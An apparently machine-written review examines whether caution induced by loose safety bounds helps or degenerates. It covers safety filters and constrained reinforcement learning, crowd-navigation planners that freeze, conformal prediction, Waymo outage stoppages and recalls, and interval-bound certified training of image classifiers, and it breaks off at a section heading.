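# Does caution learned from loose safety bounds generalise usefully or degenerate?

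## Safety bounds, looseness and the kinds of caution

A safety bound is a computed upper limit on how much harm a system could do. Engineers use bounds because they usually cannot work out the exact worst case. Nobody can check every path that pedestrians might take around a robot, or every small change to a photograph that might fool an image classifier, but a computer can often calculate a limit that the worst case cannot exceed. If a system takes only actions whose bound is below an agreed threshold, the true harm also stays below that threshold, as long as the assumptions behind the calculation hold.

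Safety bounds nearly always overstate the danger, sometimes by a lot. An overstated bound is still valid, so no proof or check fails, and the downside appears only in how the system behaves. A system trained or restricted using such a bound may take more care, stop doing its task, or learn habits that look careful in training but are dangerous elsewhere. Which of these to expect is an open question. The most direct test would train the same system several times, varying only the gap between the bound and the true danger, and then put each copy in unfamiliar conditions. Nobody seems to have published that experiment. The existing evidence comes from work in which other things changed along with the gap, so it is important to identify the source of the caution in each case.

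### Sound bounds, certificates and filters

A bound is *sound* if the true worst case never exceeds it, and its *looseness*, or slack, is the gap between the two. Write $R(a)$ for the true risk of an action $a$ and $U(a)$ for the bound on it. Then

$$U(a) = R(a) + s(a), \qquad s(a) \ge 0.$$

Soundness fixes the sign of $s(a)$ and leaves its size open. (The number 1 is a sound bound on any probability.)

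Safety bounds become loose wherever a calculation replaces a complicated set of possibilities with a simpler, larger one. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that track a set of states forward in time by enclosing it in a box or another simple shape. The shape must cover the true set at every step, so it is usually a little too big, and the excess can accumulate over successive steps. Interval bounds on neural networks, which pass a lower and an upper limit through each layer, loosen in much the same way.

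In other methods the excess multiplies. *SPoRt* (2025) bounds the chance that a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) breaks a safety requirement. It starts from a figure $\epsilon$ for an older policy and multiplies it at each step by a factor $\alpha_t \ge 1$ that caps how far the new policy may depart from the old one. With $\alpha_t = 1.01$ the bound grows 2.7-fold over 100 steps and about 145-fold over 500, however safe the new policy is. More computation can sometimes tighten a loose bound. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) tests a policy against a whole region of possible models. A loose enclosure of that region can leave the bound above the limit even when the policy is safe, and cutting the region into smaller cells can lower the bound.

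A *certificate* is a proof, usually by a sound bound, that a system meets a stated property on a stated set of inputs. In control engineering, the certificate takes the form of a function $h$ on the system's states. Wang and colleagues require the set where $h(x) \ge 0$ to lie inside the permitted region, and from every state in the set, some sequence of controls must keep the system there. Many different functions can pass this test for the same vehicle, and the sets they define are often smaller than the largest safe set. Wang and colleagues call it a "false unsafe" when a certificate leaves out a safe state, which may reduce task performance but not safety. The dangerous error is a "false safe", when a certificate includes an unsafe state.

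A *safety filter*, or shield, applies a certificate while the system runs, checking each proposed action and blocking or changing those it cannot show to be safe. It needs a monitor to check actions, a rule for intervening, and a fallback policy to take over when the proposed action fails. The fallback is also a source of slack. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that many filters pass an action only if a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt, could still bring the system to safety afterwards. Such a filter can override a plan that would have stayed safe without the manoeuvre. They compare a filter that considers switching to the backup only at the next time step with one that also searches over later switching times. They prove that the searching filter leaves the original plan unchanged in every state where the simpler one does, and possibly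 in more.

Much research on safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, uses a different formalism, the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). This is a sequential decision problem with a reward to maximise and a separate cost that must stay under a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r(x_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c(x_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

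Here $\pi$ is the policy, $x_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost, and $d$ is the limit. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. The formula contains no bound and no slack. An algorithm for solving it usually uses an estimate of the cost, which can be too high or too low.

The cost in the formula is also an average over one particular environment. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, and it can change a policy's cost even if the policy stays the same. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study an insulin-dosing agent that learns on one simulated patient and then treats others, whose bodies respond to insulin differently.

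### A worked example

Suppose a delivery robot must cross a busy square, and its operator allows a collision risk of at most 0.02. Advancing straight across has a true risk of 0.01 and earns a reward of 10. A detour has a true risk of 0.005 and earns 6. Waiting has no risk and earns nothing. The robot has no access to the true risks, only to an upper bound on each, which equals the true risk plus the same slack $s$. It takes the action with the highest reward among those whose bound is at most 0.02.

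| Slack $s$ | Bound on advancing | Bound on the detour | Bound on waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0 | The robot advances |
| 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.012 | The robot takes the detour |
| 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.016 | The robot waits |
| 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.021 | No action passes; a fallback decides |

Behaviour changes in jumps, at slacks of 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. Loosening the bound between these jumps loses no reward, but loosening it from 0.012 to 0.016 crosses the jump at 0.015 and removes all the remaining reward.

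Suppose delivery vans start to use the strip of pavement where the robot waits, raising the true risk of waiting to 0.05 while the other two risks stay the same. With a slack of 0.016, the new bounds are 0.026 for advancing, 0.021 for the detour and 0.066 for waiting, so no action passes. If the fallback is to stand still, as it often is, the robot waits, at two and a half times the allowed risk and for no reward. Advancing and the detour were both truly within the limit, so the robot has rejected two acceptable actions for the one with the highest risk and the lowest reward. The bound was sound throughout, but a sound bound only guarantees that the actions that pass are within the limit, and the robot uses the fallback even though it hasn't passed.

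This example illustrates the kinds of caution. *Useful caution* lowers true risk, also under shift, while the agent still does its task. The detour halves the risk of advancing and keeps six tenths of the reward, both before and after the vans arrive. *Degenerate caution* gives up the task for little or no reduction in true risk. Before the vans arrive, the robot that waits gives up the remaining reward of 6 to remove a risk of 0.005, a quarter of what its operator allows. (Whether that reduction is "little" depends on how bad a collision is, a judgement that numerical measures of overcaution have to make explicit.) *Brittle caution* is safe in training conditions and unsafe outside them. Waiting is brittle because it becomes unsafe once the vans arrive, so the same behaviour can be both degenerate and brittle. *Reward collapse* is a fall of task reward to about the level of doing nothing,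 or below it. The term describes only a score, which does not show why the reward fell or whether anybody is safer.

In the example, every action has equal slack, so the bounds rank the actions in their true order of risk, but real bounds may not preserve that order. If slack grows with the length of the route, it might be 0.008 for advancing and 0.016 for the detour, which gives bounds of 0.018 and 0.021. A robot trained to minimise the bound while still crossing would then learn to advance, although the detour is half as risky.

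Whether slack hurts performance also depends on where it lies. Wang and colleagues put several certificates into the same filter and had a simulated car race around a track in sets of 100 trials, counting the gates it passed in collision-free trials. With the loosest certificate, a neural network with a false-unsafe rate of 36.8%, the car passed an average of 90.5 gates without a crash, more than with any other method. With the exact largest safe set, it passed 80.1, also without a crash. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network was precise in the states that the task needed and overly cautious elsewhere. The ranking may also depend partly on the particular racing controller, so it doesn't establish that loose certificates are faster in general. But it does show that a system can have a lot of slack overall without being overcautious.

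### Three causes of overcaution

A robot that will not cross the square need not be suffering from a loose bound. A strict limit has the same effect. Set the slack to zero and the allowed risk to zero as well, and the robot waits, with a perfectly accurate picture of the danger. In fact, when the slack is the same for every action, the two causes are mathematically identical from the outside, because

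$$R(a) + s \le d \quad \text{exactly when} \quad R(a) \le d - s.$$

A bound with a slack of 0.016 under a limit of 0.02 produces the same choices as an exact bound under a limit of 0.004, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching the robot. The observer needs to know the limit and have some independent estimate of the true risk.

The difference matters because designers may want a strict limit. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that for robots near people or vehicles in safety-critical zones, no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, so the cost limit should be zero. Most earlier work uses positive limits, such as 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a standard suite of simulated robot tasks. An agent may have to give up reward to meet a zero limit, but any reward it loses to slack in the bound serves no requirement that the designers set.

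The remaining cause is an optimiser that gets stuck. Wagner and colleagues give a small example. An agent earns its reward by moving from a first state to a second, where one action is safe and another incurs a cost. The best policy moves to the second state and then always acts safely, for full reward and zero cost. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a widely used algorithm, never finds it. A new CPO agent sometimes takes the costly action, which violates the zero-cost limit, so the algorithm makes recovery updates that ignore reward and cut cost as much as each small step allows. Moving to the second state more often would raise the cost for now, so no update makes that move more likely. If the agent starts out making it half the time, its return can never exceed half of the best. Loose bounds don't cause this failure, because every cost in the example is exact. The zero limit alone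 doesn't cause it either, because a policy with full reward satisfies that limit. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised update that requires only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction does reach the best zero-cost policy in problems with finitely many states and actions.

This suggests that we can tell the causes apart by changing one while holding the other two fixed. If the agent resumes its task when the bound is tightened, with the limit and training method unchanged, then the bound was the cause.

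Real cases mix the causes. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a grid maze similar to the worked example. A short path to the goal usually has a low cost but carries a small chance of a cost far above the limit. A longer path gives less reward and has a fixed cost within the limit. An agent that constrained the average of its worst outcomes should have taken the long path, but when the chance of a very high cost on the short path was low enough, it took neither. McCarthy and colleagues reason that the agent overestimated the cost of the long path and so explored too timidly. When they changed only how it explored, steering it towards uncertain actions that might have high reward and low cost, it found the long path. The limit was unchanged, so strictness cannot explain the failure. The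 maze is best counted as a failure of optimisation that began with an overestimate. The overestimate resembles slack, but it was learned, had no guarantee behind it, and could be overcome by bolder exploration alone.

### Bounds used when acting and bounds used in training

A designer can apply a bound while the system acts, while it learns, or both. A bound applied only while the system acts leaves the learned policy unchanged. For example, Kwon and colleagues' insulin shield adds bonuses and penalties to the policy's preferences among actions without changing the policy's parameters. Overcaution from such a shield is reversible. If the delivery robot has learned to advance but a filter with a slack of 0.016 holds it still, a tighter filter lets it move again right away.

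The drawback is that the policy never learns to adapt to the filter. At a slack of 0.012, the robot proposes to advance, and a simple filter rejects this and switches to the fallback, which makes the robot wait. The same thing happens at the next attempt. The filter would have accepted the detour, but nothing in training gave the robot a reason to propose it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) addresses this by using the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy experiences the consequences of each override and learns strategies that avoid unnecessary ones. A more basic reason to filter during training is that, as *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) notes, poor performance while learning is tolerable, but safety has to hold in every episode.

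A safety bound used in training shapes the policy partly by determining what the agent sees. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, study walking robots with a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a region its designers consider safe. Because the designers draw that region conservatively, the controller takes over far more often than the robot would have fallen. The training data therefore come from a mix of the robot's own policy and the recovery controller, and the observed return is that of the mix. Daneshmand and colleagues prove a limit on how far this return can differ from that of the robot's own policy, and the limit shrinks as the safe region grows. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent trained with a safety filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it.

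Researchers disagree about how much all this reduces performance in the long run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that hard constraints during training need not limit the performance a policy can ever reach, contrary to what it reports as a common view. In its setting, a policy trained inside a filter, with no knowledge of the filter, eventually performs as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. But however long a policy trains, it can't earn the reward for an action that the filter always blocks. A robot that trains with a slack of 0.016 never crosses the square by either route, so it can't learn from experience that crossing is rewarded. Tightening the bound after training would permit the crossing but give the robot no reason to attempt it, so it may well keep waiting after the vans arrive.

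## Planners that stop because no path looks safe

A robot can get stuck like the delivery robot at the edge of the square without having learned anything. Many mobile robots use a planner, a program that predicts where nearby people will walk, checks possible routes against the predictions and picks a new route several times a second. If the predictions leave no route open, the robot stops. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this the "freezing robot" problem. Above a certain level of crowding, the planner rejects every way forward, although a usable path typically exists.

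### How a planner freezes

The trouble starts when the planner predicts each person separately, as if nobody else were there. A common tool for this is the Kalman filter, which can assume that people keep walking at constant velocity apart from random accelerations. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes the uncertainty about a person's position and velocity, and for future steps it develops as

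$$\Sigma_{t+1} = A\,\Sigma_t A^{\top} + F\,W F^{\top}.$$

The matrix $A$ carries the present uncertainty forward, and the second term adds uncertainty from the accelerations. Measurements shrink $\Sigma$ while the robot watches someone, but the robot has no measurements of future positions when it plans, so the uncertainty grows with the planning horizon.

Suppose a robot 0.5 metres wide approaches two people in a corridor 4 metres wide. They are walking 1 metre and 3 metres from the left wall. The region each person might occupy has a radius of 0.3 metres now, and the radius grows by 0.25 metres per second. The gap between the regions is now 1.4 metres, but the robot will take 3 seconds to reach the people. By then each region will have a radius of 1.05 metres, and together they will cover the whole width of the corridor. The planner finds every route blocked and stops, even if the gap between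 the people stays at 1.4 metres.

It seems obvious that better predictions would help, and several research groups tried to improve them or to cap the uncertainty. In this corridor, a cap would work. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect predictions of individuals fail once a crowd is dense enough. If the planner knows the paths $\bar z^{(1)}, \dots, \bar z^{(n)}$ of all $n$ people exactly, the expected cost of a robot path $f^{(R)}$ reduces to

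$$J\big(f^{(R)}\big) = c\big(f^{(R)}, \bar z^{(1)}, \dots, \bar z^{(n)}\big),$$

where $c$ adds up the length of the path and the penalties for collisions. Each extra person adds a fixed track across the same floor, so the cheapest path can only become more expensive, and eventually every path runs into someone. Uncertainty spreads the people over more of the floor and makes matters worse. If four people walk abreast down the corridor, 1 metre apart, the gaps between them are 0.4 metres and the robot does not fit, however good its predictions are.

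People get through such crowds because others make room for them. The tracks in the formula should therefore depend on the robot's path, but independent prediction leaves this out. Trautman models the robot as one more walker, with a joint probability distribution over everybody's paths that favours combinations in which people and robot avoid each other. The planner finds the most probable combination and follows the robot's part of it. If someone doesn't make room, new measurements soon outweigh the expectation that they will, and the robot goes around them. Trautman rejects the alternative of predicting how the crowd would respond to each path the robot might take, because it assumes that the robot can fully control the crowd, which would make it obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

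Treating people as immovable overstates the risk of moving forward, much as a loose bound does, and the overstatement grows with the crowd. Unlike a sound bound, though, this assumption can also understate the risk, because people can react in ways that increase the danger. During Trautman's trials, one person in the dining hall kept stepping in front of the robot as it turned to look for a way out.

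### Tests in real and recorded crowds

Trautman tested several planners in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, in 488 completed runs. The robot had to cross 6 metres of floor at no more than 0.3 metres per second. He followed it, stopped it whenever a collision looked imminent, and counted those runs as unsafe. The planner that predicted each person's movement independently was unsafe in 63.5% of 126 runs, and the full cooperative planner in 19.4% of 108. A simpler cooperative planner, which predicted individuals more crudely than the independent planner did, was unsafe in 28.1% of 89. This is good evidence that modelling mutual avoidance matters more than predicting individuals well, although Trautman was judging his own planners. Above 0.8 people per square metre, close to a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd, the cooperative planners mostly failed too.

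The independent planner's caution made the robot less safe. When the planner found no way through the crowd, it often made the robot creep along the walls, and the robot's steering was too imprecise to avoid hitting them.

A simpler "reactive" planner could only drive straight ahead, at the highest speed for which it estimated the chance of a collision to be below 0.3. In dense crowds it hardly moved until people cleared, and it completed no run at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. Since a limit of 0.3 is lenient, the planner probably froze because its estimate ignored people's willingness to step aside and because it could not steer around them. Human operators drove the same robot through 85 runs without an emergency stop, and at most densities the full cooperative planner was nearly as fast as they were.

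Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, compared a planner with human walkers using recordings of a busy street scene. They removed one pedestrian from the recording and gave the planner that person's start and destination. The pedestrian had walked between those points, so at least one path through the crowd had to exist. The results below come from 181 runs of about 10 metres each. The 0.21-metre threshold is the closest that any two people in the recording came to each other.

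| Walker or planner | Runs closer than 0.21 m to someone | Runs over 25% longer than the human's path | Longest path, relative to the human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0% | – | – |
| Cooperative planner | 5% | 1% | 1.3 times |
| Cooperative planner with random search | 17% | 62% | 3.9 times |
| Dynamic window planner | 24% | 48% | 4.1 times |
| Learned policy (SARL) | 17% | 1% | 1.5 times |

The two cooperative planners use the same model of the crowd but search it differently. One refines promising paths step by step, while the other draws 100,000 random combinations and keeps the best. Cooperative solutions are rare among random draws, so the random search took long evasive detours. Poor optimisation caused these detours, but overstating the risk would produce the same behaviour. The dynamic window planner, a widely used reactive method, has no model of cooperation and took similar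 detours. Both planners also came too close to people more often than the better cooperative planner did, so their detours didn't make them safer. The test's main weakness is that recorded people can't react to a robot. Trautman and Patel suggest using such tests to rule planners out, not to approve them.

SARL ("socially aware reinforcement learning") is the only planner here that learned its behaviour. Trautman and Patel trained it in five simulated environments, and its caution depended heavily on how crowded they were. After training in a corridor with 0.5 people per square metre, it froze in the recorded crowd, which had only about 0.2. In 71% of runs its path was over 25% longer than the human's, and the worst was 23.8 times as long. Training in the same corridor with a third as many people gave a policy that came within 0.21 metres of someone in 21% of runs. The table shows the best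 of the five policies, which learned in a sparse circular arena. SARL used no safety bound or explicit risk limit, so its overcaution and undercaution came from the training conditions and carried over to a different crowd.

### Regions calibrated on observed errors

Cooperative planners reduce freezing, but their models of human behaviour come with no guarantee. Many recent planners get one from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets the size of a prediction region from errors already observed. For example, an engineer with 99 recorded walks can measure the largest prediction error on each, sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, $q$. A tube of radius $q$ around the next predicted path will then contain the person's true path with probability at least 90%. The planner keeps the robot at least a fixed safety distance from the tube. The true path may still leave the tube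 up to one time in ten, so the bound isn't strictly sound.

The guarantee also requires the new walk to be statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones, and a robot can break this condition just by changing its plan. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) describes the resulting circular problem, in which the plan depends on the size of the tube and the right size depends on how people react to the plan. The method starts with a deliberately large radius, runs the resulting plan several times and measures how far people stray. The next radius is based on those measurements plus a margin for people's reaction to the new plan. The method bounds that reaction by a constant times the size of the change in the plan. The tube can then shrink without losing the guarantee. The first radius must be valid and still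 leave a path open, and such a radius could be hard to find in the crowds where planners freeze.

Other planners adjust the radius while the robot moves. The radius grows after a miss, when the prediction error exceeds the radius, and shrinks a little otherwise. This keeps the long-run rate of misses near a target even when people's behaviour changes. But a run of misses can inflate the regions until they cover the floor, and a planner that treats them as forbidden then cannot find a path.

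### CoCoNav

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, try to avoid this by separating the making of a plan from the checking of it. Their planner treats closeness to people as a cost and not as forbidden, so large regions don't leave it without a plan. A separate check certifies the plan only if it satisfies

$$c_j^{\tau} \ge d_{\text{safe}} + q^{\tau} + \varepsilon$$

for every tracked pedestrian $j$ and each of the next 12 time steps $\tau$. Here $c_j^{\tau}$ is the planned gap between the robot and the pedestrian's predicted position, $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the required clearance, $q^{\tau}$ is the current error radius for predictions $\tau$ steps ahead, and $\varepsilon$ is a small reserve.

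If the plan fails, CoCoNav applies the same check to a short list of alternatives, such as holding still, slowing down, or braking in a straight line or a turn. It picks from those that pass by weighing safety margin against speed and smoothness. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway. In every case, it carries out only the first command before planning again.

Braking without a certificate is what the delivery robot did when the vans arrived. The difference is that CoCoNav records each such step, and the record enters its guarantee. Over $T$ steps,

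$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k} V_{k+1} \;\le\; \delta + r_T + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k}\big(B_{k+1} + N_k\big).$$

$V$ is 1 whenever the robot comes closer to someone than the required clearance, and $\delta$ is the target rate of misses. The term $r_T$ shrinks to zero over long runs, $B$ marks steps on which the robot has lost track of a pedestrian, and $N$ marks steps on which no action passed. If $\delta = 0.1$ and no action passed on 30% of steps, the guarantee would allow a violation rate of at least 40%. Guo and colleagues don't report how often no action passed, so the strength of the guarantee in their tests is unknown.

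CoCoNav's regions get looser as the crowd grows because it calibrates the error radius on the combined error for the whole crowd (the square root of the sum of squared errors), then applies that radius to each pedestrian separately. If the robot mispredicts 12 people by the same distance, the combined error is $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, times that distance.

Even so, CoCoNav rarely froze. Guo and colleagues simulated three kinds of crowd flow with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians, running each combination 10 times. The robot reached its goal in time in 83 of the 90 runs and had a collision in two. With 4 pedestrians, it always succeeded and never collided. With 8 or 12, depending on the flow, it succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs, ran out of time in 0% to 20%, and collided in 0% to 10%.

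A rival planner, ACP-MPC, also uses adaptive conformal regions, and it did freeze. Against an oncoming crowd of 8, it never reached the goal in time. In a separate comparison with 8 people walking in all directions, its error radius repeatedly became infinite and it succeeded in only 20% of runs, while two planners with more stable radii succeeded in all of theirs. This is close to the test for a loose bound, which is whether the robot resumes its task once the bound is tightened. It may not be a clean test, because the account of ACP-MPC's failures suggests that it also kept the regions as hard constraints, which have an effect of their own. When Guo and colleagues tested a version of their own planner with penalties so high that they were almost prohibitions, its travel time averaged 46.8 seconds, compared with 28.8 for CoCoNav. ACP-MPC's caution also had little visible safety benefit.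 With people walking in all directions, it collided in one run of ten and the other two planners collided in two each, a difference too small to mean much.

The crowds in these tests were thin. Twelve people in a 10-by-10-metre square is 0.12 per square metre, less than a quarter of the density at which Trautman's reactive planner failed. CoCoNav has also run on a four-legged robot, but Guo and colleagues report no success or collision rates for those runs.

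### Tighter regions for a learned policy

Conformal regions can also shape what a robot learns. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) train a policy with a penalty for entering or coming very near the regions around people's predicted positions. Earlier work used circles, which have to grow in every direction to cover errors that mostly lie along one line. Li and colleagues use ellipses that stretch along the direction of past errors, which cut the average area by 60%, from 0.885 to 0.352 square metres. They also cap the radius of every region at 1 metre, which stops the regions from covering all the floor space but gives up the conformal guarantee.

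The policy was tested in the kind of crowd it was trained in and in three unfamiliar ones. The table compares it with GenSafeNav, a 2025 method that trains with circles, and ORCA, a hand-written rule that assumes everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions. Each cell gives the percentages of runs that ended in success, collision and timeout.

| Crowd | ORCA | GenSafeNav | Policy trained with ellipses |
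|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 64.5 / 31.3 / 4.2 | 97.3 / 2.7 / 0.0 | 97.8 / 2.2 / 0.0 |
| People crossing the route | 16.2 / 29.8 / 53.9 | 70.6 / 26.8 / 2.6 | 77.7 / 21.4 / 1.0 |
| People merging into the route | 32.6 / 42.6 / 24.8 | 77.4 / 19.9 / 2.7 | 84.8 / 13.3 / 1.9 |
| People speeding up | 48.0 / 51.3 / 0.7 | 69.8 / 30.1 / 0.2 | 75.4 / 24.3 / 0.2 |

ORCA often froze when people crossed its route, so assuming mutual avoidance doesn't prevent freezing if the crowd behaves differently. The learned policies almost never froze, but their collision rates rose more than fivefold in every unfamiliar crowd, so their caution was brittle rather than degenerate. Loose bounds can't explain those collisions, because the ellipses meant to contain people's positions were too small. In the crossing crowd, they contained the true positions about 80% of the time, against a target of 90%.

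Li and colleagues also trained a version of their own policy with circles instead of ellipses and changed nothing else. Among the crowd-navigation experiments, this comes closest to varying only the looseness of a bound and then testing under shift. In the three unfamiliar crowds, the ellipses raised success by 5.4, 4.2 and 1.0 percentage points and lowered collisions by 4.2, 1.9 and 0.8 points, so smaller regions went with safer behaviour. But in the crossing and merging crowds, where Li and colleagues report average coverage, the ellipses also contained people's true positions more often than the circles did. The gain may have come from regions that fit people's movements better, rather than from their smaller size.

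### Robotaxis that stopped, and robotaxis that did not

Caution has also stopped robots on public roads. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes how driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages. It responded by giving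 its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross more decisively.

No evidence shows that these stops came from a formal safety bound. Waymo's account suggests that the cause was a confirmation procedure that could not cope with a citywide outage. The closest parallel with the freezing robot is treating each vehicle separately. An analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such gridlock may be hard to clear if an operator handles each car independently.

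Eleven months later, the problem was too little caution. On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight freeway incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more within days of a software update meant to reduce them. An earlier recall suggests how caution about one danger can lead to another. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, explains that cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, partly because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. There is no evidence that the changes Waymo made after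 the power cut caused any of these failures.

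## Image classifiers trained on interval bounds

Planners for crowds rarely have a sound bound, because nobody can compute everything that people might do. Sound bounds are routine for image classifiers, because a neural network is a fixed series of arithmetic operations and a computer can bound its output over a whole set of inputs. Researchers can then measure how loose the bound is and how training on it changes the network.

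The danger here is an *adversarial example*, an image that the network misclassifies after a change so slight that people barely notice it. Researchers usually let every pixel change by up to a fixed radius $\epsilon$. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a radius of 2/255 allows a change of up to two steps. *Natural accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, can show that the network gives the right class for every image within the radius.

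A classifier's caution takes the form of insensitivity, because it has to give the same answer for all the images in a neighbourhood. In the extreme case, it gives the same answer for every image. No attacker can change that answer, but the classifier is useless, like a robot that never crosses the square.

### Interval bounds by hand

Finding the exact worst case within the radius is NP-complete and can take time exponential in the size of the network. *Interval bound propagation* (IBP) is a fast substitute that replaces every number in the network with an interval guaranteed to contain it.

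*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) gives the example of the network $y = 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. The ReLU is a standard network component that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie in $[-1, 1]$, their sum lies in $[-2, 2]$, the ReLU's output in $[0, 2]$, and $y$ in $[0, 2]$. This bound is exact because $y$ can take every value from 0 to 2.

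Now suppose a network copies a single input $x$ into two neurons and then subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, IBP computes

$$[-1, 1] - [-1, 1] = [-2, 2].$$

The intervals record each neuron's range but not that both neurons hold the same number, so the calculation allows for an impossible case in which one copy of $x$ is 1 and the other is $-1$.

This kind of error builds up with depth. Suppose each layer takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $a + b$ and $a - b$. Two such layers turn $(a, b)$ into $(2a, 2b)$, so numbers that start in $[-1, 1]$ end in $[-2, 2]$. IBP computes $[-2, 2]$ after one layer and $[-4, 4]$ after two, which is twice too wide. This factor doubles with every further pair of layers, so after ten layers the intervals are 32 times too wide. If each layer also multiplies its outputs by 0.6, the true range shrinks by 28% every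 two layers while the intervals grow by 44%. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) proves that intervals can expand like this while the true set contracts in networks that repeat the same kind of step along a long input.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the general formula for networks without ReLUs. If the layers have weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$, the half-widths of the output intervals are

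$$\text{exact: } \; |W_L \cdots W_1|\,\epsilon \qquad\qquad \text{IBP: } \; |W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\epsilon,$$

where $|\cdot|$ makes every entry positive and $\epsilon$ stands for a list with the same radius for every input. In the exact formula, effects with opposite signs cancel before the bars apply. IBP removes the signs layer by layer, so nothing cancels. In a two-layer network with random weights and 500 neurons in the middle, the exact intervals are on average only about 5.6% as wide as the IBP intervals, and the ratio falls exponentially as layers are added.

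A loose interval can fail to certify a network that is robust. In another example from Mao and colleagues, a small network chooses between two classes and is robust if the wrong class never outscores the right one. The wrong class's score minus the right class's score is at most $-0.3$, so the network is robust, but IBP gives an upper bound of $0.6$ and cannot certify it.

### How training on the bound changes the network

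*Certified training* minimises an upper bound on a network's worst-case loss, or a close substitute for one, so that a verifier can later prove the network robust. In interval bound propagation (IBP), the loss is calculated as if each wrong class had the largest lead over the correct class that the intervals allow. The network can lower this loss by becoming more robust, or just by becoming easier to bound while its true robustness stays the same.

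The second route restricts the weights severely. In a two-layer network without ReLUs, an input can affect an output through many hidden neurons. IBP is exact only if, for each input and output, all these effects have the same sign or are zero. If no weight is zero, a network with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs has $d^2$ combined effects, but the designer can choose the signs of only $2d - 1$ of them. For $d = 10$, that is 19 out of 100. Mao and colleagues argue that this *regularisation*, a pressure that keeps a network simple, explains much of the accuracy lost through IBP training.

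To measure the effect, they defined *propagation tightness* as the width of the exact interval divided by the width of the IBP interval. It is 1 when IBP is exact and close to 0 when IBP is very loose. For ReLU networks, they calculated it for very small changes around each image. They trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a radius of 2/255, adversarial training, which trains on altered images and uses no upper bound, gave a tightness of 0.001 and a natural accuracy of 81.2%. IBP training gave a tightness of 0.803 and a natural accuracy of 63.0%. At 8/255, IBP's tightness rose to 0.977 and its natural accuracy fell to 42.2%.

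By the end of training, the bound is no longer very loose, because training has changed the weights in ways that remove most of the slack. Someone who measured slack only in the finished network would find little and might wrongly rule it out as a cause of the low accuracy. Switching to a better verifier at that point can prove more about the network but can't restore the lost accuracy. This risk arises when a bound is used to train a system and not only to check it.

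The network's depth and width also matter. When Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at 7 layers and then dropped. Extra layers should make the training images easier to fit, but they also loosen the intervals, which seems to force stronger regularisation. Extra width loosens the intervals more slowly and mostly helped. Doubling the width of a seven-layer network raised IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 55.85% to 56.18%.

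### The paradox of certified training

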